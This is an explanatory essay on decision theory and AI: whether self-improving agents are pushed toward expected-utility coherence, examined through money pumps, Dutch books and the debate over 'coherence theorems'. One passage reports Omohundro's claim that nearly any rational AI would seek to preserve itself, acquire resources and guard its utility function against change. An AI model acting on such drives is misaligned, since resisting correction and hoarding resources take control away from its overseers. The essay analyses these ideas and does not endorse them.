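# Whether pressure toward expected-utility coherence makes self-improving agents reason alike

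## The claim that self-improvement leads to expected-utility maximization

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes the rule's use as a norm for how people should decide from its use, often in classical economics, as a description of how they do decide.

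Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have put the rule to a third use, to predict what future machines will be like. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving programs, argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove whatever in its preferences and beliefs wasted its resources. He thought it would end up maximizing expected utility, whatever its original design. If he was right, agents that started with nothing in common would come to resemble each other, at least in how they weigh their options.

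### Preferences, credences and utilities

In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm, animal or program. An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the first when both are available, and it is indifferent if it is equally willing to take either. Preference in this sense doesn't require feelings. A lottery is an option with one or more possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A ticket that pays $10 one time in a hundred is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed $10. A credence is the agent's degree of belief that something is true, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome compared with other outcomes.

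Suppose that the result of an act A depends on which of the states s₁ to sₙ is the true one. Write P(s) for the agent's credence in a state, and u(A, s) for the utility of what A brings about in that state. The formula is then

EU(A) = P(s₁) × u(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(A, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) × u(A, sₙ).

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explains the formula with fruit. An agent gives an apple a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade its apple for a coin flip that yields an orange on heads and three plums on tails. Either result beats an apple, so the agent should accept whatever its credence about the coin. If tails yields only one plum, the decision depends on that credence. An agent that thinks the coin is fair gets an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the apple's 1, and accepts.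 An agent with the same tastes that puts heads at one in four gets 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 and keeps its apple. The break-even credence in heads is one in three.

### The four axioms and what follows from them

Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results is only one way to combine wants with uncertainties. A cautious agent might rank options by their worst outcome, while another might consider only the most likely outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for the weighted sum in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started with preferences over lotteries, assumed that these preferences obey a few conditions, and derived the utilities from them. Modern textbooks usually list four conditions, called axioms.

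Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under independence, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that yields B with the same probability, and otherwise C. The chance of C is the same in both gambles, so it should make no difference. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. This means that no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs all others however small its probability.

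Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures on different scales. A result like this, which derives an expected-utility description of an agent from axioms about its preferences, is called a representation theorem.

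Continuity lets us assign utilities by comparing sure outcomes with gambles. If an orange has a utility of 1 and having nothing has a utility of 0, the utility of an apple is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between a sure apple and a gamble that yields either an orange or nothing. If that probability is one in two for an apple and one in four for a plum, their utilities are 0.5 and 0.25. These utilities are the fruit prices from the earlier example divided by two, and they lead to the same choices.

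Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the 1950s, and Yudkowsky uses an adapted form. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first choice requires that u($1 million) be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires that 0.45 × u($5 million) be greater than 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the reverse of the first requirement. No utilities fit both choices, even if extra money quickly loses value.

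Yudkowsky then shows how the inconsistency can lose someone money. The second pair of gambles is the first pair behind a coin flip. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives the player either the sure million or the 90% chance of five million, depending on how a switch is set. The switch starts on the sure million. Before the flip, someone with the common preferences pays a penny to move it to the 90% chance of five million. When the coin comes up tails, they prefer the sure million and pay another penny to move the switch back. They would have had the same gamble and saved two cents if they had left the switch alone. Yudkowsky describes demonstrations like this one as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he does not claim to have proved one.

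Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with probabilities that are given, as at a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the theory to cases like a horse race, where the agent isn't given the odds. Their axioms yield both a utility function and a set of credences. In the debate about AI, an agent is called coherent if its preferences and beliefs can be represented as maximizing expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities.

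### Choosing as if, and computing

A representation theorem links one pattern of preferences to another and implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* states that the theory is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and does not recommend one, and that rational agents need only act as if they maximized expected utility. An agent might do this without having the concept of expected utility.

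Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about how many lives he saves. His options include a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that would save a hundred, and a $1 million liver transplant for one boy. If no reallocation of his budget would save more lives, his choices will look as if he had put a price on a life. He will have bought whatever costs less than, say, $500,000 per life and turned down whatever costs more, leaving aside purchases too large for the money he has left.

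Robert may find the idea of such a price repellent. Perhaps he just rearranges the items on the list until he can see no further improvement. If nothing on the list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then a price of $510,000 describes his behavior exactly as well as a price of $590,000, and there is no fact about which of them he "really" uses. His decision procedure, the computation by which he reaches a choice, is rearranging the list, and the price only describes the result.

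### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), from a conference that September, states the argument most plainly. His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) makes the same case at length and concludes that self-improvement causes systems to converge to an architecture that comes out of von Neumann's work. A shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in a conference volume in February 2008.

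The argument starts from the premise that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, because making its own algorithms more efficient will help it do better at its task from then on. Omohundro (2008) doubted that engineers could prevent self-improvement and compared it to water finding its way downhill.

Anything a system does, whether proving theorems or building bridges, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. Omohundro then defines a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

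Omohundro used this definition to justify the older theory in a different way. Von Neumann, Savage and the others asked readers to accept a list of axioms as marks of rationality. Omohundro saw that there is little reason to expect an AI with a complicated history to obey a particular list of axioms. He thought a stronger argument was that a system that breaks them is worse off as a result.

His example is a circular preference. An agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it drives from one to the next and ends up where it began, having used up time and energy. This is usually called a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives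 a variant in which each taxi ride costs $50. An agent that starts in Palo Alto with $600 fares as follows.

| Move | Preference behind the move | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start in Palo Alto | – | $600 |
| Palo Alto to San Francisco | San Francisco over Palo Alto | $550 |
| San Francisco to Berkeley | Berkeley over San Francisco | $500 |
| Berkeley to Palo Alto | Palo Alto over Berkeley | $450 |

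After three more laps, the agent has spent all its money and is still in Palo Alto. If it had stayed at home, it would be in the same city with all $600. The loop is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because San Francisco would need a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley, and therefore a higher number than itself. The example assumes that the agent cares consistently about money, or about something money buys, even though its preferences about cities are inconsistent. It also assumes that each of the three preferences is worth at least $50 to the agent, and that the agent decides on each ride without considering where the series will lead.

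Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank the three cities, and any of them would stop the loop. Yudkowsky makes this point about pizza toppings. The argument shows that some consistent order is better than going in circles, but it doesn't help in choosing the order. If six copies of the commuter each adopted a different ranking, they would all stop going in circles, but they would settle in three different cities.

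An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even when it knows the outcome of every choice. Omohundro considered two other kinds of choice more important: those with objective probabilities, like a bet on a roulette wheel, and those with partial information, like a bet on a horse. In these cases the agent can be vulnerable to what he calls a Dutch bet and most writers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent believes that a coin has a 60% probability of landing heads and a 70% probability of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

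The last premise is a theorem, which Omohundro (2009) states in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. Any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function and some subjective probabilities, which it revises by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Otherwise it is open to exploitation, which he defines as losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. A self-improving system looks for its vulnerabilities and removes them, and a system with no vulnerabilities behaves as a rational economic agent. This should hold whether the system began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover.

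Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits this argument to both Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Philosophers dispute whether the coherence theorems support it. It is also an open question whether an agent with incoherent preferences would want to make them coherent, since it could judge the change only by the preferences it already has.

### Why foresight matters to the argument

Omohundro distinguishes self-improvement from older forces, such as natural selection, that push in the same direction. Natural selection corrects irrational behavior only in situations that actually occur. When Omohundro was young, a male bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and returned every day for a month, gaining neither territory nor offspring. He observes that if such bumpers had been common, males that ignored them would soon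 have outbred those that did not, but the bird's ancestors had never encountered one. He explains human irrationality in the same way, holding that it appears in situations that seldom came up during our evolution. He offers no evidence for this bold generalization in the talk beyond a passing reference to the literature.

Markets also correct only the mistakes that competitors have found. A trader who finds an irrational customer has an incentive to take the customer's money, and the losses push the customer toward better habits. Self-Aware Systems' *Coopetition in biology economics and AI* (2009) summarizes the idea on one slide, which says that competition pushes systems toward economic rationality. But a mistake can persist if nobody offers the bets that would exploit it.

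On this account, a self-improving machine doesn't need a competitor or an accident to expose its faults. It can examine its own design, imagine situations in which that design would fail, and correct the fault before they occur. The argument for complete convergence depends on this foresight. Without it, agents would be coherent in the situations their history had tested but not necessarily in others, and two agents with different histories would have different gaps in their coherence.

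Omohundro adds a condition: the machine has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Finding a fault takes computation, which uses the same time and free energy that the repair is supposed to save, so finding some faults will use more resources than the faults would ever waste. Omohundro is more guarded in a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), than he was in 2007. There he says that a sufficiently powerful system should aim to approximate the best behavior possible at its level of resources, and that it becomes more rational as those resources grow. He describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" toward which self-improving systems move, but leaves open how close any of them gets.

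### Yudkowsky's weaker version

Yudkowsky accepts that no physical agent will be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence would take too much computation. In an example from Arbital, an agent considers a difficult conjecture and thinks it is, say, 30% likely to be true. A moment later, someone asks how likely it is that the conjecture and a helpful lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof, so the agent answers, say, 40%. The two answers are inconsistent, because two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, and the agent has received no new evidence about the world. To avoid every such inconsistency, an agent would have to think of all the relevant lemmas in advance.

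Yudkowsky argues that human observers will not be able to predict, in advance and in detail, any large incoherence in the behavior of a highly optimized agent. An incoherence simple enough for people to foresee is also simple enough for a much more capable agent to find and remove, and one large enough for people to care about will usually do enough damage to be worth removing. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that if a powerful machine is going in circles because the way out is too hard to compute, we will fail to notice the circles too. He concludes that it may make sense for us to think of such a machine as if it had consistent preferences.

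This version assumes less than Omohundro's. It is enough for the agent to recognize particular losses as losses, even if it never studies its own source code and knows none of the theorems. The pressure can also come from outside, from programmers who don't want to pay for circular taxi rides or from a training process that rewards the agent for doing better. A coherence pressure is any incentive or selection of this sort that makes an agent more coherent because incoherence causes it losses.

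Arbital lists several ways in which the weaker claim could still fail:

- Some incoherences may do no harm at all, in which case an agent has no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing them.
- A training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent and yet overlook one particular kind of fault. The agent would also have to tolerate the fault in itself, or it would remove it later.
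- Engineers might get a powerful system by running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware and then stop it from modifying itself or building other agents.
- There may be something better than probability theory and expected utility that nobody has discovered yet.

The article concedes that, among so many possible designs for a mind, there are very probably some highly optimized ones that escape the argument.

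Yudkowsky's claim is only about faults that a human, a much weaker observer than the agent, could detect. Two agents could both look flawless to us and still have different faults, each too subtle for us to find, though an equally capable agent might easily find them. The claim is a reason not to predict visible blunders from advanced AI, but it gives much less reason to think that two advanced AIs would look the same to each other.

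### Three things that might converge

The word "architecture" in Omohundro's abstract covers more than one kind of sameness, and the kinds can come apart.

Two agents may share the form of their preferences and beliefs, in that each has some utility function and some set of probabilities that together fit its choices. The theorems concern only this form, which is compatible with any tastes over cities, fruit or the fate of the world.

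Self-improving agents may also share a decision procedure, though they can agree on a bet without doing so. In the earlier bet of an apple against an orange for heads and a plum for tails, one agent multiplies utilities by credences and adds. Another follows a learned rule of thumb, accepting whenever heads seems likelier than one in three. Given the same credences, they will never disagree about this bet, but only the first could evaluate it if a pear replaced the plum. Omohundro expected the procedure to converge too, but he needed a separate argument for it. A system that foresees many rounds of self-modification has to make sure that its later versions still serve its present goals. If those goals are only implicit in a complicated algorithm, a careless change could alter them unnoticed, as when Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent becoming a book-burning one. So the system will want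 to write its utility function down explicitly and protect it. This argument concerns protecting goals and doesn't depend on money pumps, so it could fail even if every representation theorem established all that Omohundro needed from it.

Finally, two agents may make the same decisions, but coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Two commuters with the same circular preferences would drive the same loop even though neither is coherent. The agent that trusted the coin and the agent that distrusted it were both coherent and used the same formula, but only one gave up its apple. Omohundro never suggested that goals would converge. He said that a wealth-seeking machine would devote its resources to earning money and an altruistic one to trying to create world peace, and he regarded the choice of utility function as the critical issue for the people who build these systems.

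Omohundro did expect some overlap in behavior, because resources are useful for almost any goal. "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) describes tendencies he thought nearly every rational system would have unless its goals opposed them: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources, and to look for new ways of meeting its goals. A chess machine and a peacemaking machine would both gather energy and protect their code. They would use the energy for different purposes, and their shared drive to acquire it would make them compete if there wasn't enough for both.

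## What money pumps and Dutch books establish

Omohundro's last premise was that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't involve losses. Omohundro's conclusion requires showing that an agent that violates any one of the four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) can lose something and get nothing in return.

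In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to give a money-pump argument for each expected-utility axiom. For an argument to succeed, an agent that violates the axiom must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows in advance every offer it will receive. Gustafsson requires this knowledge because losing money to someone with better information needn't reflect badly on one's preferences. One such situation is enough, however unlikely, because he thinks the rationality of preferences can't depend on which offers the agent happens to meet.

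### Transitivity

The circling commuter of the previous section prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose it lives in Palo Alto, and someone will offer it a free move to San Francisco, then a free move to Berkeley, then a move back to Palo Alto for $50. It would rather pay $50 to live in Palo Alto than stay in Berkeley. If it considers each offer by itself, it accepts all three and ends up back in Palo Alto with $50 less.

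An agent with foresight can do better by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. Once in Berkeley, the agent would pay to return home to Palo Alto. Accepting the move to Berkeley would therefore leave it in Palo Alto with $50 less. It prefers San Francisco to that outcome, so it will turn Berkeley down. Knowing this, it accepts the first move, to San Francisco, stays there and pays nothing.

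By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight had disposed of the money pump. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, writes that he had argued this himself before he found, in the autumn of 1997, a pump that works on agents with foresight. The exploiter only has to be persistent. In the version that Gustafsson describes, the exploiter makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the agent turns down. Backward induction now goes as follows:

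- Suppose the agent has accepted San Francisco. If it turns down Berkeley, the same offer comes again, and it will accept because no more offers follow. If it accepts Berkeley at once, it will use the last offer to go home for $50. It prefers home less $50 to Berkeley, so it accepts at once.
- Suppose instead that it has turned down San Francisco. If it accepts when the offer comes again, it will end up in Berkeley. If it refuses again, it will accept the last offer and end up in San Francisco. It prefers Berkeley, so it accepts.
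- At the start, then, accepting leads to Palo Alto with $50 less and refusing leads to Berkeley. The agent accepts, goes round the loop and pays.

This reasoning requires the agent to expect sensible choices from itself even at points it could reach only by mistake, but an agent that has just made a mistake may have little reason to trust itself. Gustafsson therefore prefers a pump that he and Rabinowicz published in 2020. The exploiter first asks for $50 to go away. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers Berkeley, and if the agent refuses again, San Francisco. The agent would accept San Francisco at the end, so the middle offer amounts to a choice between Berkeley and San Francisco, and the agent would take Berkeley. The opening demand therefore amounts to a choice between Palo Alto less $50 and Berkeley, so the agent pays. Every choice that backward induction recommends here would end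 the series, so the argument only has to assume that the agent stays rational until it makes a mistake. If the exploiter adds enough earlier and larger demands, it can get more than $1 million.

All these pumps assume that the agent considers only the options it still has. If it could stick to a plan of refusing every offer, it would stay at home and pay nothing. The next section covers agents that do this. Rabinowicz accepts that foresight doesn't protect agents with circular preferences, but he denies that this vulnerability alone makes the preferences irrational.

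Transitivity also applies to indifference, but the case for it there is weaker. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in a coffee and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. This person is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, so there is no loop of strict preferences to exploit. Gustafsson creates such a loop by constructing three gambles whose outcomes depend on which of three events happens.

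| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| H | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| K | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

G is as good as H in two of the events and better in event 1. H has the same advantage over K in event 3, and K has it over G in event 2. An agent that always prefers a gamble with this kind of advantage therefore prefers G to H, H to K, and K to G, and an exploiter can use that loop to take its money. But if the three events are equally likely, all three gambles offer the same chances of the same cups. The coffee drinker could reasonably be indifferent among them, and could give up the principle about gambles rather than the ties between cups.

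### Independence

An agent might prefer a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences resemble those in Allais's test. They violate independence because each gamble in the second pair is an 11% chance of getting the option with the same prize in the first pair (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10).

In Yudkowsky's switch example, an agent that foresaw the second payment would have left the switch alone. Gustafsson's money pump works even on an agent that looks ahead.

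Suppose a lottery has tickets numbered 1 to 100, and an agent holds a gamble that pays $5 million if the winning number is 10 or lower. Before learning the winning number, the agent will learn whether it is 11 or lower. If it is, someone will offer the agent a sure $1 million in exchange for the gamble. The agent knows all this, and before the draw it can pay $100 to cancel the offer.

The agent reasons backward. If the number is 11 or lower, it will hold a 10/11 chance of $5 million and will swap this for a sure $1 million. So if it keeps its $100, it has an 11% chance of $1 million. If it pays the $100 to prevent that swap, it has a 10% chance of $5 million. It prefers the 10% chance even at a cost of $100, so it pays.

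| Plan | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 to cancel the later offer | $5 million − $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Pay nothing, then decline the swap | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Pay nothing, then accept the swap | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Whichever ticket wins, the agent is $100 worse off than if it had paid nothing and declined the swap. An expected-utility maximizer would have no use for the $100 contract, because learning that the number is 11 or lower would not reverse its ranking of the two prizes.

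One could object that the free plan was never open to the agent, since it couldn't make its later self decline. Gustafsson grants that paying is sensible given these preferences. He is criticizing the preferences themselves, which prevent the agent from carrying out the free plan.

This tree works only against an agent that reverses its preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a stronger form of independence, which also forbids an agent that prefers A to B from being indifferent when both prizes depend on the same chance. Gustafsson deals with this agent by making A slightly worse, but still preferred to B. The agent was indifferent between the chance of A and the chance of B, and it likes the chance of the worsened A less than the chance of the original, so it must now prefer the chance of B. This reverses its preference between the prizes themselves, so the pump works against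 it too. The extra step relies on transitivity and completeness.

The Allais paradox needs another pump, because the agent may never have compared the sure million with the 10/11 chance of five million. In Gustafsson's version, which replaces Allais's francs with dollars, people choose between $1 million for certain and a mixture: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million, yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin flip gives someone with these preferences one of their less favored gambles, either the 11% chance or the mixture. After the flip, they would pay $2 to swap it for the one they like better. Before the flip, however, their overall chances are the same with or without the swaps, at 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, so swapping only adds the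 fee. Someone who foresees the swaps would pay $1 beforehand to prevent them, although they could have kept the starting gamble and paid nothing.

### Completeness

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. If the agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap between the options, and its preferences are incomplete.

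The simplest pump for completeness, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, has two offers. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg less a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. Someone offers it B for A and, if it accepts, then offers it A− for B.

| A for B? | B for A−? | The agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | A |
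| Yes | No | B |
| Yes | Yes | A− |

An agent that accepts both offers ends with A−, when it could have kept A. It can do so without acting against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A−. But it doesn't prefer to make either trade, so it can also keep the egg, or trade once and keep the album, and lose nothing by its own standards. The circling commuter, by contrast, had to act against a preference to avoid paying. The scheme is also a poor one for the exploiter, who may only have swapped an album for an egg.

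Gustafsson tries to turn this into a pump that forces a loss. He reasons that if an agent accepts both trades, its sequence of choices is irrational, so one of the choices must be. He concludes that it is the swap of A for B, because when the agent later swaps B for A−, A is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. He argues that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would have kept B. From this he derives a rule of precaution that an agent shouldn't give up an option if it would then face a choice between a worse version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worse version.

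The rule protects the agent in Chang's tree but makes it lose money in a longer one. The agent again starts with the egg. Until it accepts something, it receives four offers in turn: the egg less $1, the egg less $2, the album, and the album less $1. If it refuses them all, it keeps the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album less $1, so it might choose either at the last offer. The rule of precaution therefore requires it to accept the album at the third. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could leave it with the egg less $2 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so the rule requires it to accept, and it pays $1 for an egg it already had.

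This argument needs more premises than the pump against circular preferences. One is that the agent ignores options it has already turned down. EJT replies that an agent can avoid being money-pumped in either tree, without acting against any preference, by keeping track of those options. The next section examines that policy.

### Continuity

Most people prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death. Someone with these preferences violates continuity if they wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for the chance of a second candy bar. Gustafsson has an argument against violating continuity, but he calls it only "almost a money-pump argument".

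Suppose that this person holds a gamble that yields two candy bars with probability q and death otherwise, and that an exploiter offers to remove the risk of death for a penny. The person will pay the penny however close q is to 1, even if the risk is one in a billion billion. When q is very close to 1, the exploiter almost certainly takes the penny and gives nothing in return. Gustafsson makes a similar argument about an agent he calls fanatical, which would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of some great prize.

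In both cases the agent's money buys a real, if slight, change in the odds. The argument shows that the agent would pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but not that it would accept a sure loss. Gustafsson therefore has to add a principle that forbids coming arbitrarily close to a sure loss, and he concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses.

A better money-pump argument for continuity is unlikely to be found. In a footnote, Gustafsson describes a rule that prefers the gamble with the lower chance of the worst outcome and compares the chances of the next worst only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and he reports that no money pump can inflict a sure loss on it. Avoiding sure losses is therefore not enough to make an agent maximize expected utility.

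### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

The four axioms concern preferences, and a Dutch book is meant to show that credences must also obey the laws of probability. The agent in the previous section was too confident in both sides of a coin. Another agent might go wrong when adding chances together. Suppose it gives Arrow and Bolt each a 30% chance of winning a race, but gives only a 50% chance that one of the two will win. A ticket pays $100 if the claim on it is true, and the agent will buy or sell any ticket at its credence times $100. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on Arrow and one on Bolt for $30 each, and buys a ticket on "Arrow or Bolt" from it for $50.

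| Winner | Arrow ticket | Bolt ticket | "Arrow or Bolt" ticket | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | +$70 | −$30 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Bolt | −$30 | +$70 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Another horse | −$30 | −$30 | +$50 | −$10 |

If its credence in "Arrow or Bolt" had been 70%, the bookmaker would have reversed the three trades. Only 60% leaves him no opening.

The Dutch book argument depends on how the agent prices its bets. An agent that multiplies the prize by its credence is already doing some expected-value reasoning, and one that demanded a wide margin on every bet would be harder to exploit. As EJT points out, the argument also doesn't constrain most preferences. The circling commuter could have coherent credences and still pay to go around its loop.

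A related argument concerns how credences should change. The standard rule, conditionalization, is that when an agent learns something, its new credence in a claim should equal its earlier credence in that claim given what it has learned. Suppose an agent gives a low barometer reading a probability of 50%, and gives rain a probability of 60% given a low reading, but its updating rule would set its credence in rain to 40% once it saw a low reading. Before the reading, a bookmaker sells it two tickets. One costs $60 and pays $100 if it rains, with a full refund if the reading isn't low. The other costs $10 and pays $20 if the reading is low. If the reading is low, the agent gains $10 on the barometer ticket but loses $20 by selling back the rain ticket at its new price of $40, for a net loss of $10. If the reading isn't low, the agent gets its refund on the rain ticket but still loses the $10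 it paid for the barometer ticket.

To arrange this, the bookmaker has to know beforehand how the agent will revise its beliefs. If the agent has no settled rule, he can't tell which side of the opening bets to take. He also has to be there after the reading to make the last trade. An agent that sees the whole scheme in advance could decline the opening bets, just as foresight stops the simple money pump. Rabinowicz compares his own pump with a Dutch book of this type, aimed at agents whose current credences are out of line with the ones they expect to have later, and concludes that the Dutch book also needs a persistent bookmaker.

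The complete class theorem comes closest to what Omohundro wanted, because it does concern dominated strategies. It applies to policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. As EJT states it, an agent's policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero.

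A street vendor, for example, might choose between selling umbrellas, ice cream and newspapers. Umbrellas are worth 10 to him if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, ice cream is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, and newspapers are worth 4 in any weather. If he tossed a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream, he could expect 5 whatever the weather, so selling newspapers is a dominated strategy, and it is not the best choice at any probability of rain. If newspapers were worth 6, nothing would dominate them, and they would be his best choice if he put the chance of rain between 40% and 60%.

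The example starts with a number for how good each result is, and the theorem supplies only the probabilities. EJT objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over what the agent does in each set of circumstances. It therefore can't be used to show that an agent with preferential gaps or circular preferences will follow a dominated strategy.

### The dispute over the word "theorem"

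EJT argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, though writers on AI safety have often claimed this. He reviews the results they usually cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive an expected-utility representation from axioms about preferences, without reference to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief, Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes part of what it would need to prove. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences to dominated strategies, but they rely on possibly false assumptions about how agents choose.

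EJT traces the mistake to Omohundro's "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", and argues that Omohundro overlooked two axioms, completeness and continuity. Omohundro showed that an agent should have no circular preferences and took this to mean that it would rank all its options in a single order. But an agent can avoid circular preferences and still have pairs of options that it doesn't rank, like the egg and the album. Omohundro presented his argument about gambles with known odds as a simpler variant of a 1987 paper by Green. EJT points out that Green assumed continuity and every other axiom except independence, and claimed to have given even independence only "a qualified bolstering".

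Many of the comments under the post were about its title. One critic wrote that the theorems are real and plainly bear on whether agents are coherent, and that one might as well say there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. (Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.) Others preferred a looser definition of a coherence theorem, as any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. EJT answered that people may use the term as they like. The premise of the argument about AI is false on a strict reading, and on a loose reading it is true but doesn't support the conclusion. This part of the dispute is about terminology, and both sides could agree on what mathematicians have proved.

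The same critic also denied that the writers EJT quotes believe every advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The critic argued that a powerful system could be coherent except in some corner case that never comes up, and that this flaw would hardly matter. EJT replied that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He thinks agents with gaps in their preferences are counterexamples, since they can avoid dominated strategies in every situation, however unlikely.

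The critic also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system without it. Another reader suggested a system for which working out a full ranking would take too many resources, one that learned incomplete preferences by imitating people, and one that does nothing in circumstances unlike those it was trained in.

A different reply treats the agent as a black box. One commenter argued that decision theory is about what an agent does, not how it represents its wants. On this view, if an agent avoids losses by staying consistent with its past choices, it looks from the outside as if it had complete preferences all along, and the complete class theorem applies to it. EJT answered with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting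 money and has a reason to stop if it cares about flavors, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Its behavior alone doesn't show which it cares about, so anyone who hopes to predict that it will stop has to make an assumption about that. Once they do, they may also observe that its preferences have gaps.

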